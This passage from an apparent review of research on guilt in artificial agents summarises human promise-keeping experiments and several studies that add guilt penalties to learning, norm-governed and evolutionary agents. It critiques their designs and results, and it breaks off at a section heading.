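Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of promises from the effect of expectations by switching partners. He ran six sessions in Jena with 192 participants, who exchanged messages in pairs before a computer picked one of each pair to choose between the same two options as B. Half of these deciders then got a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received, but the new partner didn't know about the switch.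 A recipient who had been promised a roll therefore expected one just as much after a switch as before.

Deciders who had made a promise and kept their partner rolled 73% of the time. Those who had made a promise but were switched to a partner who had received one from someone else rolled 54% of the time, although their beliefs about the recipient's expectations were not significantly different. Those who had made a promise but were switched to a partner who had received none rolled 52% of the time, although they believed this partner expected less. If people kept promises to avoid disappointing others, it shouldn't have mattered who made the promise, so Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their word for its own sake.

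Charness and Dufwenberg had already argued against a fixed dislike of lying as the explanation. Among people with the same guess about A's trust, those who could send a message were no more likely to roll than those who could only receive one. In their later experiment, *Broken Promises* (2008), B could send only a bare promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they did when no messages were possible. If giving one's word were binding in itself, a bare promise should have changed behaviour too, though sending one may hardly feel like giving one's word. They read the results as mainly favouring guilt aversion.

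These findings are compatible if people feel guilty mainly about disappointing expectations they raised themselves. Ellingsen and colleagues' participants learned of an expectation they had done nothing to create, and Vanberg's switched deciders faced one that somebody else had created. Neither experiment tests this interpretation directly, but if it is right, it would make a designer's job easier, since a program can record its own promises much more easily than it can estimate what others expect.

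The promise effect also persists under greater privacy. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the trust game under a double-blind procedure, to test whether people had kept their promises because of their reputation or because an outsider was watching. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. People's motive for keeping promises in this game therefore seems to be internal, as an agent's would have to be for it to need less monitoring.

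### Guilt terms in artificial agents

Researchers first applied these ideas in simple simulations. Benoit Gaudou, Emiliano Lorini and Eunate Mayor (2014) modelled moral guilt in the prisoner's dilemma, with players who judge each outcome by how close it comes to an ideal. They considered two ideals, one based on everyone's combined welfare and the other on that of the worst-off player.

The choice between such ideals affects whether defectors can exploit the agent. Suppose guilt grows with the shortfall from the best reachable outcome, as in Lorini's formula. If the ideal is the highest total payoff, cooperating improves the outcome even against a defector, because the total rises from 0 to 1. An agent with enough guilt will then cooperate with anyone. If the ideal is to help the worst-off player, cooperating with a defector makes the outcome worse, because the lowest payoff falls from 0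 to −1, so the agent cooperates only with cooperators.

Later work mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward. A designer can add a guilt penalty to the reward during training, a technique called reward shaping. The program then learns to avoid whatever triggers the penalty, without an explicit rule about guilt.

Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind applied Fehr and Schmidt's formula to groups of five agents in two video games. In Cleanup, the agents eat apples, which grow only if some agents leave the field to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back only where enough other apples remain nearby, so picking too many ruins the crop. Since agents earn rewards at different times, the formula's penalty compares running totals in which older rewards count for less. Every agent can see everyone's total.

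The guilt term worked well in Cleanup. Purely selfish learners failed there, but in groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned the water while the others ate. Cleaning reliably reduces this kind of guilt because it produces apples for agents that have fewer. In Harvest, the guilt term brought only a small improvement, because the gaps between agents changed too quickly for them to learn when to hold back.

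Envy, by contrast, didn't help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent could protect the crop by fining the others. Each fine took 50 points from its target and 1 point from the agent imposing it, so the group lost a huge share of its earnings to punishment. Guilt avoided those losses in Cleanup, but only when most of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". An institution that relied on guilt to avoid the losses from punishment would need to know that nearly all of the agents had it.

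The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty. They think the penalty works as an early warning, because a learner has trouble connecting eating an apple now with a shortage much later. If they are right, guilt in these games mainly solves a learning problem, so it is useful even to agents that would gain from cooperating in the long run.

*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) bases guilt on disappointed expectations instead of inequality. Its agents have a simple theory of mind, a model of what others think. Each agent estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate. It uses these estimates to work out what the partner expects to earn. If the partner earns less, the agent loses θ times the difference. Unlike Battigalli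 and Dufwenberg, Nguyen and colleagues don't subtract the part of the shortfall that the agent couldn't have avoided, so an agent can lose points for a shortfall that its partner caused.

They tested the agents on the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it. In one version, two stag hunters get 40 points each and two hare hunters get 20 each. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 30. This is an easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma, since a player who is sure the partner will cooperate does best by cooperating too, though one who is not sure may hunt hares to be safe.

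Nguyen and colleagues prove that enough guilt makes hunting the stag together the only stable outcome in which neither player chooses at random. How much is enough depends on φ, the payoff that the partner expects. For these payoffs, and for values of φ above 20 and up to 30, the condition is:

θ > 20 / (φ − 20)

θ must exceed 4 if the partner expects 25 points, and 20 if the partner expects 21. If the partner expects 20 or less, no value of θ is high enough, because hunting hares does not disappoint the partner. Battigalli and Dufwenberg found the same limitation, which means the agents first have to raise each other's expectations during training.

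In the experiment with these payoffs, agents with a theory of mind ended up cooperating more than guilt-averse agents that never updated their beliefs about what their partner thought. The difference was clearest when both had started out unlikely to cooperate. Nguyen and colleagues then built a version on a 4 × 4 grid, where agents had to learn to move towards their prey. Inequity-averse and guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate, but selfish agents didn't. When they started near the hares, the guilt-averse agents with a theory of mind learned fastest. However, the agents found out after each game whether each player had been following a cooperative strategy, and they knew what their partner would earn in every case. A robot would have to infer both the strategies and the payoffs.

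Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi (2023) compared several moral rewards in learning agents, some based on consequences and others on norms. One of them penalises an agent for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. This requires no estimate of what the partner expects, and it comes closer than inequity aversion to registering a wrong that the agent has done. (Researchers have since used moral rewards to fine-tune language models as well.)

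At EUMAS 2026, a European conference on multi-agent systems, Dmitry Pavlyuchenkov and Dmitry Gubanov described a more recent agent with a richer inner state, though it isn't clear that this state includes guilt. According to Naked Science's *Выиграть — не значит быть довольным* ("Winning doesn't mean being satisfied"), the agent rates every round of a game for its own payoff, fairness, its relationship with its partner and its safety. These ratings affect its mood and fatigue. A fast system then suggests an impulsive action, which a slower system can overrule unless the emotion is too strong.

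Against a partner who always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, the version that combined both systems cooperated in 18.2% of rounds in the first third of the game and 3.0% in the last. The purely emotional version didn't learn to protect itself, and its cooperation rose from 37.9% to 42.4%. As Naked Science describes it, the relationship rating measures only how the partner has treated the agent. An agent that exploits its partner might register an unfair result, but it has no separate record of having done wrong.

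### Who chooses the weight?

In all of these models, the designer has to choose a number for how much guilt counts. Nguyen and colleagues set θ to 200 in the experiment described above. At that weight, hunting hares is a mistake even if the partner expects just over 20.1 points, so the agent will give up almost anything to avoid disappointing its partner. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. It is reasonable for a designer to pick a weight because it produces cooperation, but that cooperation isn't evidence that guilt of a natural strength would have the same effect.

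The numbers also mean little outside the games they came from. A β of 0.05 would have no effect on a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where the threshold is one third. In Cleanup, however, β applies at every time step to totals that build up over many steps.

*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* tries to use human data to set the weight of guilt in an agent's reward. Forty participants chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a partner too, and rated their happiness along the way. The paper estimates guilt as the extra drop in happiness after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice, which was 1.118 points on a 100-point scale. Learning agents then played a similar lottery game. If the decider gambled and the partner got less than the lottery's average payoff, the decider's reward fell by 1.118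 times the shortfall.

| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| People in the same kind of task | 48.4% |

The estimate behind the match is extremely uncertain. Its standard error is 7.39, so a conventional 95% range runs from about −13 to 16. The data are compatible with strong guilt, no guilt or the reverse. The study reports that the result is not statistically significant and treats 1.118 as a starting assumption. It also used only one random starting point to train each version, so the difference between weights of 1 and 1.118 could be due to chance.

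The units also differ. The regression measures points of happiness per bad outcome, whereas the learning agent's penalty is a multiple of the partner's lost payoff. Nothing in the data shows that one can stand in for the other. Measuring the weight is still a good idea, but it would take more data and an experiment that measures how much money people give up to avoid guilt.

### Is it guilt, or only a price?

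A more basic objection, even when the weight is measured well, is that a guilt penalty may be an ordinary incentive under another name. In the trust game, if B has θ = 1 and thinks A is 80% sure of a roll, 8 units of guilt reduce the value of keeping the $14 to 6, so B rolls. A fine of $8 would have the same effect. A learning program adds up rewards and penalties in the same way whatever the designer calls them.

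This objection is right about the label, but the formulas predict different behaviour. If A stops trusting B, the guilt falls with A's expectations but the fine stays at $8. The inequality penalty changes only when somebody's payoff changes. Experiments like Vanberg's can distinguish these incentives, and his found evidence against guilt based on expectations.

A designer also has to consider how an agent can reduce each penalty. An inequity-averse agent can share or, if its β is above 1, destroy its own surplus. A guilt-averse agent can meet its partner's expectations or lower them. If B warns A that he intends to keep the money, A can opt out, and B gets $5 instead of $10. But if the partner can't leave, an agent could announce that it will behave badly and then do so without guilt. Turrini and colleagues' agents also avoided guilt when they stopped caring about whoever they had wronged.

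Functional guilt, as the first section defined it, also has to prompt repair. Neither formula has a term for repair, but both can produce it if the game allows a payment after the harm. An inequity-averse agent that is ahead will hand money over if β is above 0.5, and a guilt-averse agent will compensate a partner dollar for dollar if θ is above 1. The trust game has no such move, so the model can represent guilt only as a deterrent.

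For learning agents, it matters whether the penalty still applies after deployment. Designers usually apply reward shaping during training and then deploy the strategy the agent has learned. If training has stopped, an agent that harms somebody incurs no penalty and learns nothing from it. It may have a lasting habit of cooperating, but it no longer has a state that registers the wrong and penalises the agent for it.

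The penalty also depends on measurement. Hughes and colleagues' agents could see what everyone earned, and Nguyen and colleagues' agents learned after every game who had cooperated. Training an agent this way requires someone to first collect accurate information about how its actions affect others. The trained agent might then keep behaving well when nobody is watching, which would reduce the monitoring an institution has to do later.

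## How do agents use guilt to decide whether to follow a norm?

Norm-governed agents store each norm explicitly and decide whether to obey it, whereas an agent with a guilt penalty in its utility function can behave well without representing any rule. Researchers have simulated several norm-governed agents, but usually with anger, disapproval or punishment as well as guilt, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to guilt.

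### The decision cycle

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021), in *Noe*, describe an agent with a typical decision cycle. It stores a norm in four parts: the agent that must comply, the agent to whom it owes compliance, the condition that activates the norm, and the condition that determines whether the first agent has complied. In one example, Caleb, a grocery store manager, prohibits a customer, Bob, from jumping the queue. Bob owes compliance to Caleb, standing in line activates the norm, and jumping ahead violates it.

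At each step of the simulation, the agent does the following:

1. It observes its surroundings, including the emotions that others express, and picks its most urgent desire as its intention.
2. It finds the norms that apply to it.
3. It estimates the results of each available action, including the results of obeying or breaking those norms.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimated value.
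5. It checks whether that action complied with the norms, and generates an emotion about itself.
6. It observes what the others did, and reacts to them in the same way.

Anticipated guilt belongs in step 3, and guilt after the act belongs in step 5. Suppose jumping the queue is worth 5 points to Bob. Caleb catches 40% of queue-jumpers and fines them 6 points, so the expected fine is 2.4. If Bob also expects to lose 3 points to guilt, jumping is worth 5 − 2.4 − 3 = −0.4, and he waits. Without guilt, jumping would be worth 2.6, and he would jump.

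But if Caleb goes home, jumping the queue is worth 5 − 3 = 2 points to Bob, so guilt alone doesn't stop him. Guilt still reduces how closely Caleb has to watch. If Bob felt no guilt, the expected fine would have to exceed 5 points to deter him, so Caleb would have to catch more than five in six queue-jumpers. With guilt, the expected fine only has to exceed 2 points, so catching just over one in three is enough.

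Designers differ on which factors an agent should weigh when deciding whether to comply. Natalia Criado and colleagues (2013) proposed a model in which compliance depends on self-interest, enforcement and internalised emotions. They give agents different personalities by changing the weight of each factor. Other designs add the agent's image of itself and the image it believes others have of it.

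The cycle in *Noe* refines an abstract architecture by Estefanía Argente and colleagues. According to Tzeng and colleagues, Argente's group identified four links between emotions and norms. Emotions influence how an agent reasons about norms, and obeying or breaking a norm produces emotions. Agents enforce norms by showing emotions to one another, and the emotions they anticipate lead them to comply with a norm and internalise it. Argente's group did not test how these links work together. Pérez, Argente and colleagues later added norms to emotional agents in Jason, a platform for programming BDI agents, in *Introducing norms in the reasoning cycle of emotional aware Jason agents* (2022).

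### Generosity towards one's own group

Guilt inspired the design of some early agents, but those agents did not compute it. *Agents with Moral Sentiments in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Exercise* (Bazzan, Bordini and Campbell, 1997) drew on Matt Ridley's book on the origins of virtue. Ridley argued that emotions such as generosity, and guilt about playing unfairly, stop people from being "rational fools" who make quick gains and then find that nobody will cooperate with them.

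Twelve agents, in three groups of four, played the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1. An agent that defected against a cooperator earned 5, and the cooperator got nothing. Agents gave up 1 point to enter each game. Egoists always defected. Altruists played tit-for-tat with outsiders, cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. Within their own group, they cooperated unless they were poor and the partner was wealthy.

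The group of four altruists accumulated the most points in the long run. The group of four egoists did well at first but stopped gaining once others retaliated, because an egoist then earned 1 point per game and lost 1 for playing. In the mixed group, the egoists outscored the altruists, whose generosity they could count on, though all four would have done better if the egoists had been less selfish.

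None of these agents has functional guilt. A poor altruist that defects against a wealthy member of its group keeps no record of the defection and loses nothing by it, and an egoist has no reaction to exploiting anyone. The rule describes how someone with moral sentiments might behave, but an agent can follow it without having those sentiments.

In *Moral Sentiments in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Multi-Agent Systems* (2000), Bordini, Bazzan and colleagues simulated more kinds of society. Generous agents helped their group without giving up too much themselves. The researchers argued that suitably chosen emotions could make a decisive difference to multi-agent systems, but they had tested only generosity towards one's own group. Researchers still cite this work as a forerunner. For instance, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) lists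 it among the models that predispose agents to particular moral principles.

### Deciding whether to rob

In *Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms*, Staller and Petta (2001) drew on the economist Jon Elster, who holds that breaking a social norm can trigger shame or guilt even when nobody sees it. Their agents subtract the strength of such an emotion from the value of any plan that would break the norm.

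The setting comes from a 1995 study by Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi. Fifty agents move around a grid of 100 cells with 25 items of food. Eating an item takes two turns and adds 20 points to an agent's strength. While an agent is eating, a neighbour can attack it, and the stronger of the two gets the food. Each attack reduces the strength of both agents by 4 points. Under the "finders keepers" norm, the food near an agent at the start belongs to that agent, and nobody should attack an agent that is eating its own food.

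In Staller and Petta's version, an agent's hunger is 8,000 minus its strength, and its hunger is also the value it places on attacking an eater. If the attack would break the norm, a supervising plan subtracts a fixed number N, the strength of the agent's concern for the norm. It rejects the attack if the result is negative:

value of a forbidden attack = (8,000 − strength) − N

An agent with a strength of 2,500 has a hunger of 5,500. With N = 6,000, the attack is worth −500 and the agent leaves the eater alone. With N = 5,000, it is worth 500, and the agent attacks unless it has a better option, such as eating free food.

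Staller and Petta tried nine values of N. For each they ran the simulation 100 times, with 2,000 turns per run. These are the averages for six of the values:

| Concern for the norm (N) | Attacks per run | Average strength | Spread of strength (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,308 | 4,020 | 1,722 |
| 2,000 | 9,199 | 4,059 | 1,680 |
| 4,000 | 8,431 | 4,290 | 1,571 |
| 6,000 | 5,070 | 5,018 | 1,467 |
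| 7,000 | 3,289 | 5,408 | 1,413 |
| 8,000 | 1,482 | 5,955 | 418 |

Weak concern for the norm (N = 2,000) had almost no effect, because an agent then obeys only once its strength exceeds 6,000, and the average agent never got that strong. At N = 6,000, an agent obeys once its strength exceeds 2,000, which the average agent reached about halfway through the run. At N = 8,000, agents always obey, and the only remaining attacks are ones the norm allows because the eater doesn't own the food.

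Much of the benefit comes from fighting less. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, attacks fall by about 7,800. At 8 points per attack, this saves each of the fifty agents about 1,250 points, or roughly two thirds of the rise in average strength.

The rule deters well-fed agents from robbing, but not the hungriest. This is a recognisable human pattern, but compliance then fails when food is short, which is when "finders keepers" matters most. The rule also does little for equality unless the concern is strong enough to prevent every violation. At N = 7,000, attacks fall by almost two thirds, but the spread of strength falls by less than a fifth. Staller and Petta explain that the gaps between agents open early in a run, before most agents have started to obey.

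Prudence can also reduce attacks. Staller and Petta repeated Conte and Castelfranchi's original experiment, in which some agents ignored the norm but attacked only eaters no stronger than themselves. These agents made 4,684 attacks per run, fewer than agents with N = 6,000, although they ended up weaker and less equal in strength. A fall in attacks is therefore poor evidence of guilt unless the experimenter knows that the agents are not just avoiding fights they would lose.

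In Staller and Petta's own design, only N changes between conditions. Agents don't react to attacks they see, so other agents' anger or contempt can't explain the improvement. The experiment can't establish that N represents guilt rather than shame or some other fixed internal penalty. N is also the same however much the victim loses. An agent that attacks anyway suffers nothing afterwards and makes no amends, so the design models anticipated guilt but not the guilt that follows an act. Bazzan, Adamatti and Bordini (2002), in *Extending the Computational Study of Social Norms with a Systematic Model*, continued this line of research with a more systematic treatment of emotions.

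### Guilt that starts with somebody else's contempt

Elster thinks internal emotions and sanctions from other people depend on each other. Someone who scorns a rule-breaker acts out of contempt or disgust, and the scorn hurts because the rule-breaker recognises that emotion and feels ashamed. A look can therefore be a sanction even if its target loses nothing material.

In *My agents love to conform*, von Scheve, Moldt and Fix try to turn this process into a design for artificial societies. They treat norms as mental objects that emotions help to maintain, and argue that behaviour can serve a norm without anyone intending it to. As Tzeng and colleagues summarise the theory, an agent that sees a violation feels contempt, disdain or disgust. Its reaction punishes the violator, who then feels shame, guilt or embarrassment. Other agents may obey because they fear the same treatment.

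In *Emotion-based norm enforcement and maintenance in multi-agent systems*, Fix, von Scheve and Moldt (2006) use Petri nets to model how norms emerge and persist. A Petri net is a diagram of circles and boxes connected by arrows. The circles, or places, stand for conditions, and a token in a place means that the condition holds. The boxes, or transitions, stand for events. An event can happen when every place leading into it has a token. When it happens, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places it leads to. Events that need different tokens can happen in any order or at the same time, which suits a group of agents that act independently.

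A simple net for the grocery queue could have a place for "Bob has jumped the queue" and another for "somebody is watching". When both contain a token, the event "a witness shows contempt" can occur and put a token in the place "Bob notices the contempt". If "Bob accepts the norm" also contains a token, the event "Bob feels guilty" can follow.

In this net, Bob never feels guilty unless someone sees him jump the queue. To model a Bob who has internalised the norm, the designer would add an event that leads directly from "Bob has jumped the queue" to "Bob feels guilty", without requiring a witness. Bob would feel guilty in both nets when others see him, but only the direct route would give him a reason to follow the norm when no one is watching. Drawing a Petri net at least requires the designer to decide which of these agents to build.

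Fix and colleagues emphasise internalisation as well as enforcement, so their theory allows for both. But Tzeng and colleagues object that the theory leaves emotions out of the decision. It explains how a violation leads to an emotion, but not how an agent should weigh that emotion against the benefit of breaking the norm.

### Emotion or foresight?

*Noe* combines these elements in a simulation where 400 agents travel between their homes and a grocery store that serves eight customers at a time. Each agent has at most 100 health points, loses one per step unless it eats, and dies when it has none left. The norm is to queue, but a hungry agent can push in, which makes the others wait longer.

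Agents that see another agent jump the queue respond with negative emotion, which Tzeng and colleagues interpret as anger or disdain. They assume the queue-jumper feels something like guilt or shame in response. Each emotion is a positive or negative number that lasts two steps, and several can add up. When a norm applies, the agent multiplies the estimated value of each action by a factor that depends on the emotions around it, so bad outcomes count for more when the crowd is angry.

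They compared this society with three others over ten runs of 3,000 steps:

| Society | How agents decide | Share of norm-following | Deaths | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | They always queue | All | 55.3 | 8.95 |
| Anarchy | They push in when they can't get food | 22% | 81.6 | 5.45 |
| Sanctioning | They use past experience of obeying and violating | 88% | 169.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | They also use emotions and estimated outcomes | 99% | 54.0 | 8.95 |

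The Noe agents established the norm after about 100 steps, while the sanctioning agents took about 1,500. Because of this delay, sanctioning agents that had learned to queue starved behind others that had not, and more than 40% of the society died. The survivors were healthier than the agents in any other society and waited the least, probably because so few customers were left.

Tzeng and colleagues conclude that sanctions work better in combination with emotions, but their sanctioning agents lacked both the emotions of the Noe agents and the ability to estimate what would follow from obeying or breaking the norm. An agent in this simulation loses 500 points if it dies, compared with 1 point for a violation and the negative emotion it brings, so foreseeing starvation gives it a much larger reason to change its behaviour than guilt does. Tzeng and colleagues themselves attribute the deaths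 in the sanctioning society to its agents' failure to consider severe consequences.

Testing two more societies would have helped to settle this, one whose agents estimated outcomes but had no emotions and one whose agents had emotions but made no estimates. If the agents without emotions had also learned to queue within 100 steps, the advantage would be due to estimating outcomes.

Agents in the obedient society have no emotions and make no estimates, yet they waited just as long as the Noe agents and died in almost the same numbers. So in this setting, emotions and estimates mainly led the Noe agents to do what a fixed rule would have made them do from the start. Reasoning about norms is more useful where some violations are worth allowing, as when a starving agent could push ahead of others that have plenty of food. The 1% of violations in the Noe society may have included some of these,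 but the averages don't show whether they did.

Even if emotions caused the whole improvement, it would be hard to tell which one. *Noe* represents guilt and shame by the same negative number and triggers both when other agents are displeased. An agent scolded by mistake would therefore feel guilty in *Noe*, whereas the logical definitions require it to believe that it did something wrong. The decision loop also lets an agent react to its own violation before anybody else does, which is closer to guilt, but Tzeng and colleagues did not test a version with only this reaction. They leave distinguishing between emotions to future work.

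### Can disapproval replace punishment?

*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, tests what happens when gentler reactions replace some punishments. It simulates a pandemic among 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. Agents can stay at home or visit a park, a café or a clinic that offers vaccination. The norm forbids agents with visible symptoms from visiting any of the three public places.

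A healthy agent can respond to a violation with a sanction, which forces the violator to stay at home for a few steps. It can also warn the violator about the punishment (a "tell") or show an attitude such as coldness, from which the violator can infer that punishment may follow (a "hint"). For example, Becka goes to a café with symptoms. When David is cold towards her, she feels guilty about having gone out and anxious that someone will report her, so she has both a moral and a selfish reason to go home.

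The agents learned by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every reward. An agent lost 1 point if it was forced into quarantine and 2 if it died. If it was capable of an emotional reaction to its own violation, it lost another 0.5 points for breaking the norm. Guilt over a single visit to the café thus counted a quarter as much as death, whereas in *Noe* a violation counted one five-hundredth as much.

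Hints and warnings affected learning through reward shaping. The added reward is:

F = γ × κ × (value of the threatened result) − (value already attached to the present situation)

Here γ = 0.9 makes later rewards count for less, and κ is the agent's estimate of how likely the threat is. Tzeng and colleagues set κ to 0.3 for a hint and 0.5 for a warning. If the agent attaches no value to its current situation, a hint of quarantine adds 0.9 × 0.3 × (−1) = −0.27 to the reward for going out, and a warning adds −0.45.

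They then compared five societies, averaging the results over 20 runs. To keep the amount of communication equal, they gave every society except Primitive the same overall chance of a reaction, 38%. In the Penalty society, every reaction was a quarantine. The other three had a 20% chance of a quarantine and an 18% chance of a gentler reaction.

| Society | Reactions to a violation | Infected agents at home | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated |
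|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | None | 61% | 46.3% | 41.0% | 82.4% |
| Penalty | Quarantine | 96% | 77.6% | 19.8% | 36.7% |
| Tell | Quarantine or a warning | 95% | 76.3% | 20.8% | 35.3% |
| Emote | Quarantine or an expressed emotion, plus guilt | 95% | 67.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% |
| Nest | Quarantine or a hint, plus guilt | 99% | 97.5% | 2.1% | 93.6% |

Emote, the closest to the earlier Noe agents, did worse than plain Penalty on almost every measure. More of its agents died, fewer reached their goals and slightly fewer stayed at home when infected. It did better only in needing fewer quarantines. Two captions in the paper describe Emote more favourably than the table of results does. These results give little support for replacing punishments with guilt one for one.

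Comparing Emote with Penalty doesn't isolate the effect of guilt, because quarantine punishes an infectious agent and also removes it from the café, which a cold look does not. Some of the additional deaths in Emote may therefore have occurred because infectious agents felt bad but stayed where they were. To isolate the effect of guilt, Tzeng and colleagues would have had to add guilt to the Penalty agents without changing the number of quarantines.

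The Nest society did far better than the rest. Its agents have the same self-directed guilt as Emote agents and differ only in also treating a hint as a forecast of punishment. Guilt alone didn't help the Emote agents, and Tell agents, which received a stronger forecast but apparently had no guilt, did no better than Penalty agents. The combination of guilt and a forecast may therefore explain Nest's result, but something else about hints could also be responsible, since no society had hints without guilt.

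Most of Nest's advantage may come from vaccination, which no norm required. The share of infected agents at home was between 95% and 99% in all four societies with any enforcement, but vaccination differed greatly. Even the Primitive society, with no enforcement, vaccinated more than twice as many agents as Penalty, Tell or Emote. One possible reason is that the clinic counts as a public place under the norm. Since agents mistake a healthy agent for a sick one 20% of the time, a healthy agent on its way to a vaccination could end up in quarantine. Tzeng and colleagues report that Nest agents learned that vaccination maximised their payoff, but guilt about going out while sick hardly explains why they learned this and the Emote agents did not.

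### Testing for guilt on its own

Agents without guilt can still reach cooperation through other emotions. In *Emotion as an Enabler of Co-operation*, Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave agents gratitude and anger in an iterated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation emerged although the agents didn't consider payoffs or the history of play. Anger and gratitude respond to what a partner has done, so they can make exploitation unprofitable even for a partner that doesn't care about others. If simulated agents with both anger and guilt end up cooperating, anger alone may explain the cooperation.

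*The Interplay of Emotions and Norms in Multiagent Systems* (2019) uses data from an empirical study of people to model how emotions affect whether they satisfy norms. The models also include trust and goals, which is realistic, because someone who breaks a promise to a friend may feel guilty, lose the friend's trust and miss out on something she wanted. But an association between guilt and later good behaviour could then reflect any of the three, so studying people doesn't settle whether guilt causes the behaviour.

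Simulations have an advantage here because an experimenter can put agents in situations where the motives come apart:

| Situation | Agent with guilt | Agent that fears punishment | Agent that dislikes disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks a norm and is certain that nobody will find out | It still pays a cost | No cost | No cost |
| Others blame it for something it knows it didn't do | No cost | A cost, if punishment may follow | A cost |
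| It can secretly compensate its victim | It has a reason to | No reason to | No reason to |

These tests describe what a designer might want from functional guilt, but people don't always pass them. In the experiments on targeted amends, participants were more generous only when their victims could notice, so an agent that copied them would fail the last test.

An agent could feel either guilt or shame with nobody watching, so telling them apart takes a different case. Miceli and Castelfranchi distinguish them by whether the agent holds itself responsible. Suppose a crowd shoves one agent to the front of the queue and another walks there by choice. An agent with guilt should react only if it chose to go. An agent with shame should react in both cases, because either way it is not where a good customer would be. In *Noe*, a jumper's emotion depends on the violation and on the onlookers, so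 the agent that was shoved and the agent that walked would feel the same.

Neither *Noe* nor the pandemic study includes unseen violations as a separate condition. Onlookers share a location with the violator, and when one agent learns something from a reaction, others nearby can learn it too. In the pandemic simulation, guilt is the 0.5 points that an agent loses for its own violation. A simpler test would still be worth running with the public code, setting this loss to zero in the Nest society and keeping hints and quarantines unchanged, to show how much of the result depends on guilt.

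## Can guilt-prone agents survive among agents without guilt?

In the models described so far, a designer set the strength of the agents' guilt, and the agents had to keep it for the whole simulation, however badly they did as a result. In evolutionary models, agents abandon strategies that score badly and copy ones that score well, so guilt lasts only if agents with it do no worse than agents without it.

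*When It's Good to Feel Bad* explains that evolutionary games do not represent emotional states, so an agent counts as guilt-prone if it loses points after doing wrong, whether or not it then changes its behaviour.

### How a strategy spreads

Pereira and colleagues model a population of 100 agents. Each agent follows one strategy and plays the ten-round prisoner's dilemma against the others, and its score is its average payoff per round. From time to time, an agent A compares its score with that of another agent B, and copies B's strategy with this probability:

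1 / (1 + e^(−β × (B's score − A's score)))

The parameter β determines how much scores affect copying, and Pereira and colleagues set it to 1. If the scores are equal, A copies B half the time. A copies B 73% of the time if B is ahead by 1 point per round, and 27% of the time if B is behind by the same amount. Agents therefore usually copy higher scorers, but a poor strategy can spread by luck.

Copying alone would eventually leave every agent with the same strategy, so the model also lets agents switch to a random one. These switches are so rare that a new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population therefore moves from one uniform state to another, and the share of time it spends in each state measures how successful that strategy is. A new strategy with no advantage or disadvantage has a 1% chance of taking over, since it starts with one agent in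 a hundred.

"Evolution" in these models means imitation, with no genes or offspring. A comparable process for software would be for owners to replace their agents with whichever version earns more.

### A counter, a threshold and a cost

The guilt counter from the first section rises by one whenever an agent defects. Once it exceeds the agent's guilt threshold, G, the agent has to apologise or punish itself. When it does, it loses γ points (the guilt cost) and its counter falls by one.

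*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* describes apology in this model as an honest expression of guilt that signals a commitment to cooperate in future. The agent gives up γ points, but its partner doesn't receive them, so the model includes remorse and reform without compensation.

Pereira and colleagues begin with two extreme thresholds. An unemotional agent has an infinite threshold and never feels guilty. An emotional agent has a threshold of zero, so a single defection is enough. This gives five strategies:

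| Strategy | Label in the paper | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Unemotional cooperator | C | Always cooperates |
| Unemotional defector | D | Always defects and never pays for it |
| Emotional cooperator | CGC | Always cooperates, so never has anything to feel guilty about |
| Unreformed defector | DGD | Defects, pays the guilt cost and keeps defecting |
| Repentant defector | DGC | Defects, pays the guilt cost once and then cooperates |

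The two cooperators behave identically because agents in this model never defect by mistake. An agent that anticipated guilt so strongly that it never defected would also behave the same way. The model therefore tests guilt that follows an act, and anticipated guilt cannot do better in it than simple niceness.

### When guilt ignores the partner

In the first version of the model, agents have non-social guilt, which follows their own wrongdoing, whatever their partner does or feels. Suppose a repentant defector meets an unemotional one, with the payoffs from the first section and a guilt cost of 1.1. Both get nothing in the first round. The repentant agent then loses 1.1 points to guilt and cooperates for nine rounds, losing 1 point in each, and finishes with −10.1. Its partner gets 2 points in each of those rounds and finishes with 18.

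Two repentant defectors finish with 9 − 1.1 = 7.9 points each, and two unemotional defectors finish with 0. An unemotional defector earns more than a repentant one against both a repentant partner (18 rather than 7.9) and an unemotional partner (0 rather than −10.1). Unemotional defectors therefore earn more whatever the mix of the two strategies.

Changing the guilt cost can't remove the repentant agent's disadvantage. Even with a guilt cost of zero, it would get 9 against another repentant agent, where an unemotional defector would get 18. Against an unemotional defector it would get −9, where another defector would get 0. It fails because it keeps cooperating with a partner that never cooperates. Pereira and colleagues found that unemotional defectors made up the whole population at guilt costs of 0.5, 1.1 and 10.

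### When guilt depends on the partner

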